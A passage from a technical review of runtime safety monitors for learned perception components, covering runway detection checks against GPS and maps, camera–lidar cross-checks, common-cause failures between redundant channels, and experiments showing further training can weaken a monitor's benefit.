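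$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{box}^2 + f^2\sigma_{yaw}^2 + \frac{f^2\,(\sigma_{GPS}^2+\sigma_{map}^2)}{Z^2}$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if

$$|u_{box}-u_{map}| > k\,\sigma$$

The designer chooses k. In an invented example, k is 4, the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and the standard deviations are 2 pixels for the box, 0.2 degrees for yaw, 5 metres for GPS and 3 metres for the map. The landing system has already lined the aircraft up with the taxiway, so the box is in the middle of the image.

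| Distance to the runway | Difference between box and prediction | Alarm limit | Alarm limit as a sideways distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 27 pixels | 17 pixels | 92 metres |
| 1 nautical mile | 81 pixels | 20 pixels | 38 metres |
| 0.5 nautical miles | 162 pixels | 30 pixels | 28 metres |

The monitor detects the mistake at all three distances. The difference grows as the aircraft approaches, while the lateral angle calculated from the box shrinks.

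The check can miss small errors. Yaw error contributes most to the limit when the aircraft is far from the runway, and GPS and map errors contribute most when it is close. The limit never falls below about 23 metres. The edge of a 45-metre-wide runway is 22.5 metres from its centreline, so the check could accept a box that led the aircraft to the edge. The check can distinguish a runway from a taxiway, but with these sensors it cannot confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right place.

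With k at 4 and normally distributed errors, about one correct image in 16,000 would cause an alarm, or one every 13 minutes at 20 frames per second. This assumes that the errors are independent from one image to the next. But a map error stays the same throughout the approach and a GPS error may last for minutes, so false alarms would probably come in long runs. Waiting for several bad frames before raising the alarm would not remove these false alarms.

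### Errors in the map and the position

*PASS* (2026) describes a simulator for landings in very poor visibility that provides most of this comparison. The simulator projects each runway's stored corners into the simulated images, and developers can measure the distance between these projected corners and the ones a detector finds. The projection uses the aircraft's true simulated position, so the difference reflects the detector's error alone. This helps estimate σ_box, but an aircraft in flight has no access to its true position. Users of the simulator choose the monitor and its limits.

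The map can also be wrong. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an extension of the runway data set, started from an open database of runway corners worldwide and found it "highly valuable but inaccurate". To correct it, the researchers took a picture of each runway end from a virtual globe, located the two near corners automatically and converted them to latitude and longitude. They built a separate set of coordinates for each image source. Each set suits synthetic pictures from its own source, but an aircraft would need surveyed coordinates.

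Real test data are also hard to find. According to *LARD* (2023), the original data set's real landing footage came from YouTube and contains no information about the aircraft's position relative to the runway, so researchers can use it to test a detector but not a comparison with GPS.

The detector must also reach its answer without using the prediction. *Infrared-Inertial Navigation for Commercial Aircraft Precision Landing in Low Visibility* (2019) describes a system that draws a predicted runway outline in the image and fits the real edges within margins around it. This helps the system find a faint runway in poor visibility, but the detected and predicted outlines will usually agree as a result, so their agreement is weak evidence. Hiba, Gáti and Manecy (2021), in *Optical Navigation Sensor for Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft during Final Approach*, observe that most robust runway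 detectors need input from an inertial sensor. Their own detector uses only the camera, which they present as a gain in redundancy.

### A consistency check with one camera

GPS receivers have a similar check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver with more satellites in view than it needs can test whether all the distance measurements fit a single position. As *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) explains, RAIM also calculates protection levels, the largest horizontal and vertical errors the test is not expected to detect. The right-hand column of the runway table gives a rough idea of the same quantity.

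Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted RAIM to runway images. Their network reports the pixel position of each runway corner together with an estimate of its own error. The monitor finds the aircraft position and attitude that best explain all the corners, projects the known runway back into the image from there, and adds up the squared differences, each divided by the estimated error:

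$$T = \sum_{k}\left[\frac{(x_k-\hat{x}_k)^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2}+\frac{(y_k-\hat{y}_k)^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2}\right]$$

Here (x_k, y_k) is the detected corner and the hats mark the reprojected one. Four corners give eight measurements, and position and attitude use up six of them. The remaining two make the test possible. If the network's error estimates are right, T exceeds 9.2 for only 1 per cent of correct detections, so a larger value suggests that the corners don't belong to the known runway. (The algorithm as printed has the final comparison the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

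Valentin and colleagues tested the method on LARD images and report that it can reject faulty outputs effectively. It suits cases where one corner is badly wrong and the other three are right. However, if the network finds all four corners of a parallel surface with the same shape, the calculated aircraft position moves 150 metres sideways and T stays close to zero. The monitor misses this error because it uses only the camera's evidence, which is consistent, but a GPS position would reveal it.

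### Lidar and second cameras

For cars, the older research used a second sensor mainly to find errors in recorded data. Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, checked a network that labels every pixel of a camera image as road, building, vehicle and so on. They drove an electric car around the University of Sydney every week for six months and used its lidar to find the road without machine learning. Starting in front of the car, a program moves outwards along each lidar ring and compares the angles between neighbouring points. A sharp change, such as a kerb, marks the edge of the road. The program then projects the road points into the camera image and calculates

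$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{lidar road points that the network labels as road}}{\text{all lidar road points}}$$

Images with more than 95 per cent agreement generally looked acceptable, while those below 85 per cent usually contained a serious mistake. On a heavily overcast day, many images scored above 98 per cent. On a day with strong shadows, a second group of images scored about 84 per cent, mostly from places such as partly shaded stretches under trees. Shadows hardly affect lidar, which supplies its own light, so comparison with lidar could reveal an error that might recur if the camera image were simply analysed again.

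The formula counts pieces of road that the network misses but not pavements that it labels as road, so a network that labelled everything "road" would score 100 per cent. A monitor that protects pedestrians would also need to check for pavements labelled as road.

Ferreira and colleagues describe this work as runtime monitoring, but the published experiments used recorded drives. Zhou and colleagues combined 20 earlier scans with five later ones because a single scan left much of the road uncovered. At ten scans per second, waiting for the five later scans would delay a live alarm by half a second.

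In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used a second camera to look for missed cars. They ran the same detector on the left and right images and used the measured depth to shift each box from one image to the other. A box in the right image with no match in the left suggests a car that the detector missed there. A mismatch may also come from a false detection, a poor depth estimate or a car that is visible to only one camera. They therefore used a small classifier to identify the missed cars from 11 features, including the box's position, its size and the confidence of nearby boxes.

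The researchers trained the system on images from a computer game and tested it on other game images and on KITTI. The table gives average precision, which summarises the share of flagged misses that were real across different alarm thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | KITTI, every mismatch flagged | KITTI, with classifier | Game images, every mismatch flagged | Game images, with classifier |
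|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| RRC | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Simple disagreement was already a good signal for RRC, the most accurate detector, but a poor one for the others. The scores cover only mismatches, so a car that the detector missed in both images does not lower the score, although this is more dangerous than a mismatch. Zhou and colleagues make the related criticism that the same shadows can affect two cameras.

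Ramanagopal and colleagues also looked for misses by tracking cars from frame to frame. On KITTI, with RRC, tracking flagged 1,335 misses and the second camera 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both lists. The second camera therefore found many candidates that a consistency check over time missed.

### Finding the faulty channel

A disagreement between two channels shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. This may be enough for a landing aircraft that can go around, but a system that has to continue also needs a way to determine which channel to trust.

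Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, approach the problem with a theory from the 1960s about computers that test one another. A healthy unit gives correct test results, but a faulty unit may give any result. To identify up to t faulty units in every case, a system needs n units, where

$$n \ge 2t+1$$

Four units that test each other are too few to identify two faulty ones. The faulty pair may pass each other and fail the healthy pair, while the healthy pair pass each other and fail the faulty pair. The results are then the same whichever pair is faulty, so no analysis can tell which it is. A fifth unit would give the healthy units a majority. Identifying one faulty unit takes at least three units, which is why safety systems in process plants often vote among three sensors.

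Besides having enough units, the system must have at least t others testing each unit, and the theorem adds a further condition on groups of units. Antonante and colleagues give the example of five units in a ring, each of which tests only the next. Five units are enough in number to identify two faults, but this ring can reliably identify only one. If unit 5's test of unit 1 fails and every other test passes, unit 1 may be the only faulty unit, or unit 2 may also be faulty and unit 1 may have wrongly passed it.

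On a landing aircraft, the number of position sources depends on the direction. *A Neural Algorithm for the Detection and Correction of Anomalies* (2022) lists GPS and inertial sensors for distance along the runway. The instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from the ground, adds a third source for sideways position and height, and the radio altimeter adds a fourth for height. Without the camera, a system could therefore detect a single fault along the runway, but it could identify the faulty source only for sideways position and height. The radio altimeter is also not fully independent of the other sources. It measures height above the ground below the aircraft, so the system has to correct for terrain height, which it looks up using the GPS or inertial position.

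The 2t+1 rule is a worst-case guarantee that doesn't account for differences in reliability between units. Engineers often know that one channel is far more reliable than another. If the runway network chose the wrong surface on one approach in 1,000 and GPS was badly wrong on one in 100,000, the network would be at fault in about 99 per cent of disagreements. It would then be sensible to reject the network's box when the two disagree, as long as nobody is jamming or falsifying the GPS signal.

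### Experiments with an overturned truck and false GPS readings

In a later version of the paper with the same title, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) built a monitor called PerSyS and tested it in a simulator on Apollo Auto, an open-source driving system. Apollo detects objects separately with camera, lidar and radar, and a fusion module combines the three lists. PerSyS compares the lists with one another, with the fused list and with lists from the previous moment. A test fails if an object in one list has no match in the other despite being within the other sensor's field of view. An alarm is severe if the unmatched object is in the car's own lane.

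The main scenario copied a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. The researchers ran ten versions in each of four conditions, half of them with a truck in the lane. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70 per cent of the runs with one, which led to 14 collisions.

| Condition | Severe alarm, collision imminent | Severe alarm, no collision imminent | Average time from failure to impact |
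|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, midday | 100% | 0% | 4.17 s |
| Night | 99.4% | 0.6% | 3.65 s |
| Rain and fog | 91.5% | 8.5% | 4.04 s |
| Oncoming traffic | 95.0% | 5.0% | 4.11 s |

Antonante and colleagues conclude that the monitor would have prevented nearly all the accidents. But the two percentages add up to 100 in every row, so they seem to be shares of the severe alarms, not the share of collisions that PerSyS predicted. The warning times are more directly useful. At its default speed of 25 miles per hour, the car travels about 41 metres in 3.65 seconds, and braking at 6 m/s² would stop it in only about 10 metres.

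In the rain, Apollo sometimes wrongly detected wet road as an obstacle, which caused false severe alarms. Less severe alarms were common, mostly because the camera software misdetected objects on pavements or in other lanes. A driverless car could ignore these alarms only if it could reliably identify which lane each object was in. All the results come from a simulator, whose lidar and radar data may well be less noisy than real data.

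In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. PerSyS compared the GPS position, the inertial measurements and Apollo's fused position, with a limit of 1 metre between the GPS and fused positions. It detected the fault every time. It never identified the faulty items correctly when it used only the tests from a single moment, and did so 46 per cent of the time when it also used the previous moment. Identification failed because the fusion module had accepted the false GPS reading, so two of the three items were wrong, and the system could identify only one fault.

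Testing over time helped here, but it adds less than one would expect from the number of tests. PerSyS treats each run of a module as a separate unit, so if a camera misses the truck at two successive moments, PerSyS counts two faults.

### Position without meaning

According to Ferreira and colleagues, external sensors are powerful for tasks with a geometrical component, such as finding an object or outlining the road, but simple sensor signals cannot check a purely semantic task. For example, a lidar can confirm that a flat panel stands beside the road, but not that the panel shows 30 rather than 80. A map could store the speed limit, but it would be out of date when a road crew puts up a temporary sign.

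Engineers can train a second network to recognise objects in lidar data, but the check is then another learned component. Yatbaz and colleagues warn that such a detector may appear reliable yet miss a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) finds that researchers still use mainly clean data from a single source to evaluate networks that label lidar points, and proposes tests with eight kinds of corruption. A second network may still be a useful check, because its mistakes may differ from those of the camera network, but engineers can't verify it as they would a distance rule.

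A position check may confirm an aircraft's position in only one direction. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) matches painted markings on the ground to a map. A long painted line fixes the aircraft's sideways position but not how far along the line it is, whereas a painted number fixes both. A monitor that treats the two markings alike could report agreement on the distance along a line even though the match did not measure it.

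### Misalignment, delay and cost

Two working sensors give conflicting results if the system has the wrong value for the angle between them. A one-degree error shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by 87 centimetres, which is enough to separate a pedestrian's lidar points from the pedestrian's box. In the runway example, the same error shifts the prediction by 17 pixels, when the limit at 1 nautical mile is 20 pixels. Ferreira and colleagues cite a method by Li and colleagues that monitors the alignment by comparing the movement of road features in the image with inertial measurements.

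Delay has a similar effect. *CARE* (2026), a study of where a car should direct its lidar, measured how old the newest camera frame was at each decision. The frame was 0.11 to 0.14 seconds old on average, but at least 0.42 seconds old in the slowest 5 per cent of cases. The software corrects for the car's own turning, but not for other people's movements. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres per second travels 0.7 metres in 0.14 seconds and 2.1 metres in 0.42. The monitor must either predict such movement or use a wider limit, which lets more errors through.

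An extra sensor also adds cost, weight, power consumption and maintenance, and identifying which channel is faulty may require a third channel. The burden depends on which sensors the vehicle already has. An airliner has GPS and inertial sensors, so the runway check needs mainly software and a reliable database, while a car without lidar would need new hardware.

### Fusing sensors or keeping one separate

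Most vehicles with several sensors fuse them, combining their measurements into one estimate. This usually improves accuracy but can hide a disagreement between sensors. If GPS places the runway 150 metres to the left of the camera's estimate, and a fusion program weights both equally, the aircraft will head for a point 75 metres from each estimate, which may be off the runway. Better fusion programs reject outliers before combining the measurements, but this requires a way to identify which measurement is the outlier.

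*Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) reports tests of a system that combines a radar and a camera. The radar had difficulty with pedestrians and closely grouped objects, but the camera compensated, so the fused system missed only about 0.3 per cent of objects. The system could also continue with radar alone when the camera detected nothing. However, a false object from the radar became a false person in the fused result.

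The monitor can compare the finished estimate with data from a separate sensor that the estimate does not use, and trigger the fallback if the two differ too much. The main system then loses whatever accuracy that sensor would have added. Using one lidar for both the estimate and the check saves money, but a lidar fault can then corrupt both together, much as the GPS fault did in Apollo.

### Waymo and Tesla

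Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* covers a talk by Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, drawing partly on the news site Electrek. Dolgov accepted that people drive with their eyes alone and called cameras a reasonable choice for a system that assists a driver or roughly matches one. But he argued that in driverless cars, "weak sensing" makes safety stop improving too early. As an example, he described a Waymo car that used its other sensors to drive back to the depot after its wipers caught a tree branch that blocked a camera.

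By contrast, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in a post on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety, because when their readings conflict with the cameras', the car has to choose which to use. He said that Tesla had switched off its cars' radars for this reason.

Both companies have money at stake. Waymo has built its service around expensive sensors, so it benefits if the public and regulators consider them necessary. Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar on the prospect that they will one day drive themselves, and it would face large costs if the cars turned out to need lidar.

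Musk is right that when two sensors disagree, it isn't always clear which one is wrong. But without one of them, the car gets no warning when the other is wrong. If the cameras miss an overturned truck, a car without lidar or radar gets no conflicting reading and keeps driving. His argument is stronger where lidar or radar often reports objects that aren't there, because unnecessary braking on a motorway is also dangerous.

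TechRadar, whose writer sides with Waymo, also repeats Electrek's figures. According to these figures, Waymo's cars have covered about 220 million miles without a driver and Tesla's 380,000, and Waymo has a far better crash record. The two services also differ in software, maps and routes, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the sensors.

In Dolgov's branch example, one sensor fills in for another, while Musk objects to feeding conflicting sensor readings into a single estimate. A lidar that plays no part in driving except to stop the car when its path is blocked would differ from both companies' designs.

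## Whether separate channels fail separately

A separate lidar improves safety only when it detects an obstacle that the cameras have missed. If fog hides a pedestrian from both, the lidar doesn't help, however well it works in clear air. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes two channels fail together. A monitor's value therefore depends on how well it works when the learned component fails, and its average accuracy can be a poor guide to that.

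### Two sensors in fog

In an invented example, fog occurs 1 per cent of the time. Within each kind of weather, a camera's misses are unrelated to a lidar's. The two sensors miss the following shares of objects.

| | Clear air | Fog | All weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 0.1% | 50% | 0.599% |
| Lidar misses | 0.1% | 30% | 0.399% |
| Both miss | 0.0001% | 15% | 0.150% |

Both sensors miss the same 0.15 per cent of objects, or one in about 670. This is 63 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two all-weather figures, which gives 0.0024 per cent, or one in about 42,000.

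Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the general rule. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that channel A fails in situation x, which they call the difficulty of x, and let P_A be the average of θ_A over all the situations that occur. With the same definitions for channel B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P_A\,P_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both channels, and negative if situations that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. In the fog example, the product is 0.0024 per cent and the covariance is 0.1477 per cent, so the covariance accounts for almost all the joint misses.

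Dividing by P_A gives the probability that monitor B fails when component A has already failed:

$$P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}) = P_B + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)}{P_A}$$

The lidar misses only 0.4 per cent of all objects, but it misses about 25 per cent (0.4 plus 24.7) of those that the camera misses.

A sensor that is worse on average can therefore be the better monitor. Suppose a radar misses 2 per cent of objects in clear air and 4 per cent in fog. It misses about five times as many objects as the lidar, but the radar and camera together miss only 0.022 per cent, about a seventh of what the lidar and camera miss together. Improving the lidar in clear air would barely help, because even if it missed nothing in those conditions, the lidar and camera together would still miss 0.15 per cent. An input monitor that recognised all fog and kept the car off the road would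 reduce their joint misses to about one object in a million, but the car would be out of service 1 per cent of the time.

Treating all fog alike makes the calculation too optimistic. Suppose that in half the fog, which is thin, the camera misses 20 per cent of objects and the lidar 5 per cent, while in the other half, which is thick, they miss 80 and 55 per cent. The averages in fog are still 50 and 30 per cent, but the share of all objects that both sensors miss rises from 0.15 to 0.225 per cent. A developer who tested each sensor separately and recorded only "fog" would not notice the difference.

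Developers who cannot measure the covariance may still be able to put an upper limit on it. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives an upper limit for systems with one software channel and one hardware channel, using only the software's average failure rate and information about how difficulty varies for the hardware. A similar but crude limit is possible in the fog example. If the lidar misses at most 55 per cent of objects in any conditions, the two sensors can jointly miss at most 55 per cent of the objects the camera misses, or 0.33 per cent of all objects. The developer has to find the lidar's worst conditions, which may be difficult, but does not have to know when the camera fails.

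### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The formula comes from research on conventional software. If several teams write the same program separately, a computer can run all the versions and use the majority answer. With two versions, it can at least detect a disagreement. The Airbus A310 had two such programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Estimates of the reliability of such systems usually assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

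In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

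Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the measured rates. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. A shared education does not seem to explain the mistakes, because the common faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities.

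The same experiment also partly supports using several versions. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some single versions were more reliable than some groups, so the average does not show how reliable a particular group is.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided a mathematical explanation. Their model treats each version as a random choice from all the programs that a team might write. On any given input, two versions chosen in this way fail independently. Over all inputs, however, the probability that both fail is

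$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance in difficulty across inputs cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to fail as well. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs and two such programs fail together on 0.37 per cent, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

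Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own difficult inputs, and a covariance replaces the variance. Using different methods reduces joint failures, and in theory could make them even rarer than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system. They also caution against relying on different sensors alone. Different sensors make the hardware less likely to fail together, but the programs that process their readings may still have faults that show up in the same situations.

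### Measured misses of a camera and a lidar

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector missed the same object. They ran both on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and recorded whether both, one or neither found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table gives their results as miss rates, along with the joint miss rate expected if the detectors failed independently.

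| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Lidar misses when the camera has missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 58% |
| Up to 10 m away | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 28% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 46% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 57% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 76% |
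| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 64% |

Distance is an obvious common cause of misses, because a distant object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. But distance doesn't fully explain the joint misses, which exceed what independence would predict within every distance band. Objects partly hidden behind others are probably another cause. The relative excess is largest within 10 metres, where a missed object leaves the least time to react.

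Overall, the joint misses are only about 1.5 times what independence predicts, compared with 63 times in the fog example, but the dependence is not weak. The lidar missed 39.8 per cent of all objects, so the joint miss rate could not have been higher than that. The measured joint rate of 31.2 per cent is slightly more than halfway from the rate independence predicts to this maximum.

These high miss rates don't apply directly to obstacles in a car's path, because many of the labelled objects were far away or hard to see. A detector also had to place its box accurately enough to count as having found an object. A monitor that only has to detect something solid ahead should miss less often.

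Better processing can reduce the overlap. Cao and colleagues repeated the test with weaker camera detectors and the same lidar detector. The weakest camera detector found about 13 per cent of the pedestrians the lidar detector had missed, and the strongest found 27 per cent. The camera detectors all used the same images, so at least some of the joint misses came from the software rather than the sensors.

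Cao and colleagues did not separate their results by weather or lighting, and they left out radar, so their figures cannot confirm the fog example. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites a hazard analysis that found reflective and transparent objects to be a problem for both cameras and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls independence a reasonable assumption for some isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. The assumption is less reasonable when a software fault freezes or delays the data before fusion. Rough weather combined with a worn or misaligned sensor can also produce errors that look like ordinary clutter, and a detector designed for single faults may miss them.

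### Shared data, shared inputs and shared labels

An input monitor usually learns from the same images as the component. This can work well when the images leave something out. An unfamiliar desert airstrip, for example, makes the runway network more likely to fail and the monitor more likely to raise an alarm, so the covariance between their failures tends to be negative over such cases. But the two can fail together when the images have wrong labels. If annotators had drawn the box around a taxiway instead of the runway at one airport, the network would learn the wrong answer there, and the monitor would be unlikely to raise an alarm because the scene would be familiar.

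A monitor that reads the network's internal values shares even more with the network, so it tends to fail when the network does. This happened to the runway detector's internal-state monitor under strong noise.

An output monitor that relies on the component's own description of the scene can fail every time the component does. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the collision monitor uses the detector's list of objects, the monitor misses the same pedestrians. If a separate monitor had the same miss rate but failed independently, both would miss only one pedestrian in a million.

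Channels that use different sensors may still share labels. Annotators commonly mark the objects in a scene once, and developers can use those labels to train both a camera network and a lidar network. If the annotators regularly left out people sitting on the ground, both networks could learn to ignore them, even though both sensors had recorded them. A test with the same labels would not reveal the problem, because an unlabelled person does not count as a miss. For the same reason, Cao and colleagues' figures exclude any object that the nuScenes annotators overlooked.

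Using separate teams of annotators with different instructions would make the component and its monitor less likely to fail together, much as different programming methods do for software versions in Littlewood and Miller's model. Another option is a lidar monitor that measures distances with conventional software. It needs no labels, so labelling errors can't cause both to fail, but its effectiveness still depends on which mistakes the component makes.

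### When further training weakens the monitor

An output monitor's rule may well remain valid while the component keeps learning, as Winther and Fredriksen argue, but the share of accidents the monitor prevents can change. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated such a change in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022).

A single neural network drove the car. The monitor had its own lidar, which the network did not use, and contained no machine learning. It tracked objects over two successive scans, estimated how fast the car was approaching them, and braked if the distance became too short.

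The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on 2,400 trips, 600 in each of four traffic conditions. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. They then replayed every trip with the monitor and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it faced exactly the dangerous situations that the network had created.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
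|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

Between C2 and C5, training eliminated 0.21 crashes per kilometre, but the monitor would have prevented crashes of that kind anyway. The rate of crashes it could not prevent stayed at about 0.12 per kilometre. In terms of the formula, the network's average failure rate fell, but its remaining failures were concentrated in situations difficult for the monitor.

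In heavier traffic, the car as a whole became less safe.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

All figures are crashes per kilometre. With twice the vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26 per cent less often than C2, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often. The small difference in ordinary traffic could easily be due to chance, since each figure is based on at most 600 crashes, but the results point the same way in all four conditions.

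The monitor still made every version of the network safer, and the car with C5 was safer than the car with C1. But developers commonly take a dangerous shortcut by measuring the share of crashes that a monitor prevents with one version of the network and applying it to later versions. Averaged over the four traffic conditions, the share measured with C2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5, which is 39 per cent below the actual figure of 0.174.

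Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The simulated car was very immature, since even C5 without the monitor crashed about once every three kilometres in ordinary traffic. They tested only one training sequence. The set-up did not allow the monitor to cause accidents, although on a real road unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

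They conclude that developers need to test the component and the monitor together after every change to the component, which is much more work than testing each one once. They also ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the network would make the effect worse. It plausibly could, because the network would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor recognises. Research on conventional software had already considered how the relationship between two channels changes as one improves. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the earlier models to programs that change as testers find and remove faults.

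### A worst-case test for shared parts

Engineers can find many of these dependencies by imagining that an attacker controls the learned component and knows every detail of the design. If the attacker could cause an accident despite the monitor, safety depends on the component as well as the monitor, and engineers need strong evidence that the component will not fail in that way without an attacker.

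A collision monitor that reads the detector's list of objects does not fail separately from the detector, because an attacker who deletes a pedestrian from the list also hides the pedestrian from the monitor. A monitor that only checks for a regular signal that the component is running is not independent either, because a timer can keep sending that signal after most of the driving software has crashed.

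A less obvious case is a component that can override its monitor, because it can then override correct alarms as well as unnecessary ones. Designers may want to allow this because simple monitors tend to be cautious. For example, a monitor that keeps a wide margin around obstacles might stop a car from entering a narrow alley that it could safely drive through.

Comparing the runway detector's output with GPS and a map is an independent check only if the detector cannot influence the position, the attitude or the map. If the aircraft uses the camera to correct its position estimate, an attacker could gradually shift the estimate until it agreed with a detection box around the taxiway. The same could happen by accident if the network consistently mistook the taxiway for the runway.

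Terrosi and colleagues' monitor would also fail the test, even though the network has no access to the lidar. The attacker could make the vehicle swerve towards an obstacle when it was too late to brake. A monitor that passed would prevent accidents whatever the component did, so training the component further could not weaken the monitor. A monitor that can only brake may be unable to meet this demanding standard.

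An attacker could also wait for fog. If the monitor brakes only when its lidar detects an obstacle, the car may drive on when fog keeps the lidar from detecting one. Certified control, a design by Jackson and colleagues, handles fog better because it requires the car to prove that its path is clear. If fog keeps the lidar's laser from reaching the stopping distance, the controller cannot supply the required points, and the monitor stops the car.

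## What tests show about failures caught and false alarms

A monitor could catch every error by rejecting every answer, so a useful test has to count both the errors caught and the correct answers rejected. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures for this purpose in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Dario and colleagues used a simplified version in the runway experiment, where each answer is right or wrong and the monitor accepts or rejects it.

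| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Component wrong | safety gain | residual hazard |
| Component right | availability cost | usable answers |

Suppose there are n test images. For image xᵢ, f(xᵢ) is the component's answer, yᵢ is the true answer, and m(xᵢ) is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if it does not. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Then

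$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i,\ m(x_i)=1]$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i,\ m(x_i)=0]$$

$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i,\ m(x_i)=1]$$

All three measures are shares of all images, not of the errors. The safety gain (SG) and the residual hazard (RH) add up to the component's error rate. A safety gain of 5 per cent therefore means that the monitor caught every error if the component is wrong on 5 per cent of images, but only a tenth of the errors if it is wrong on half of them.

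A monitor's accuracy, the share of images that it judges correctly, is 1 − RH − AC. Ferreira and colleagues warn that this figure can mislead when the data are unbalanced. If a component is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate but catches none of the errors. Accuracy, like the F₁ score, gives equal weight to missed failures and false alarms.

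The original definitions are broader. For every answer, Guerin and colleagues consider a safety return Rˢ, which adds up how safe the system is from that moment to the end of the trip, and a mission return, which adds up its progress with the task. The safety gain is the average difference that the monitor m makes to the safety return:

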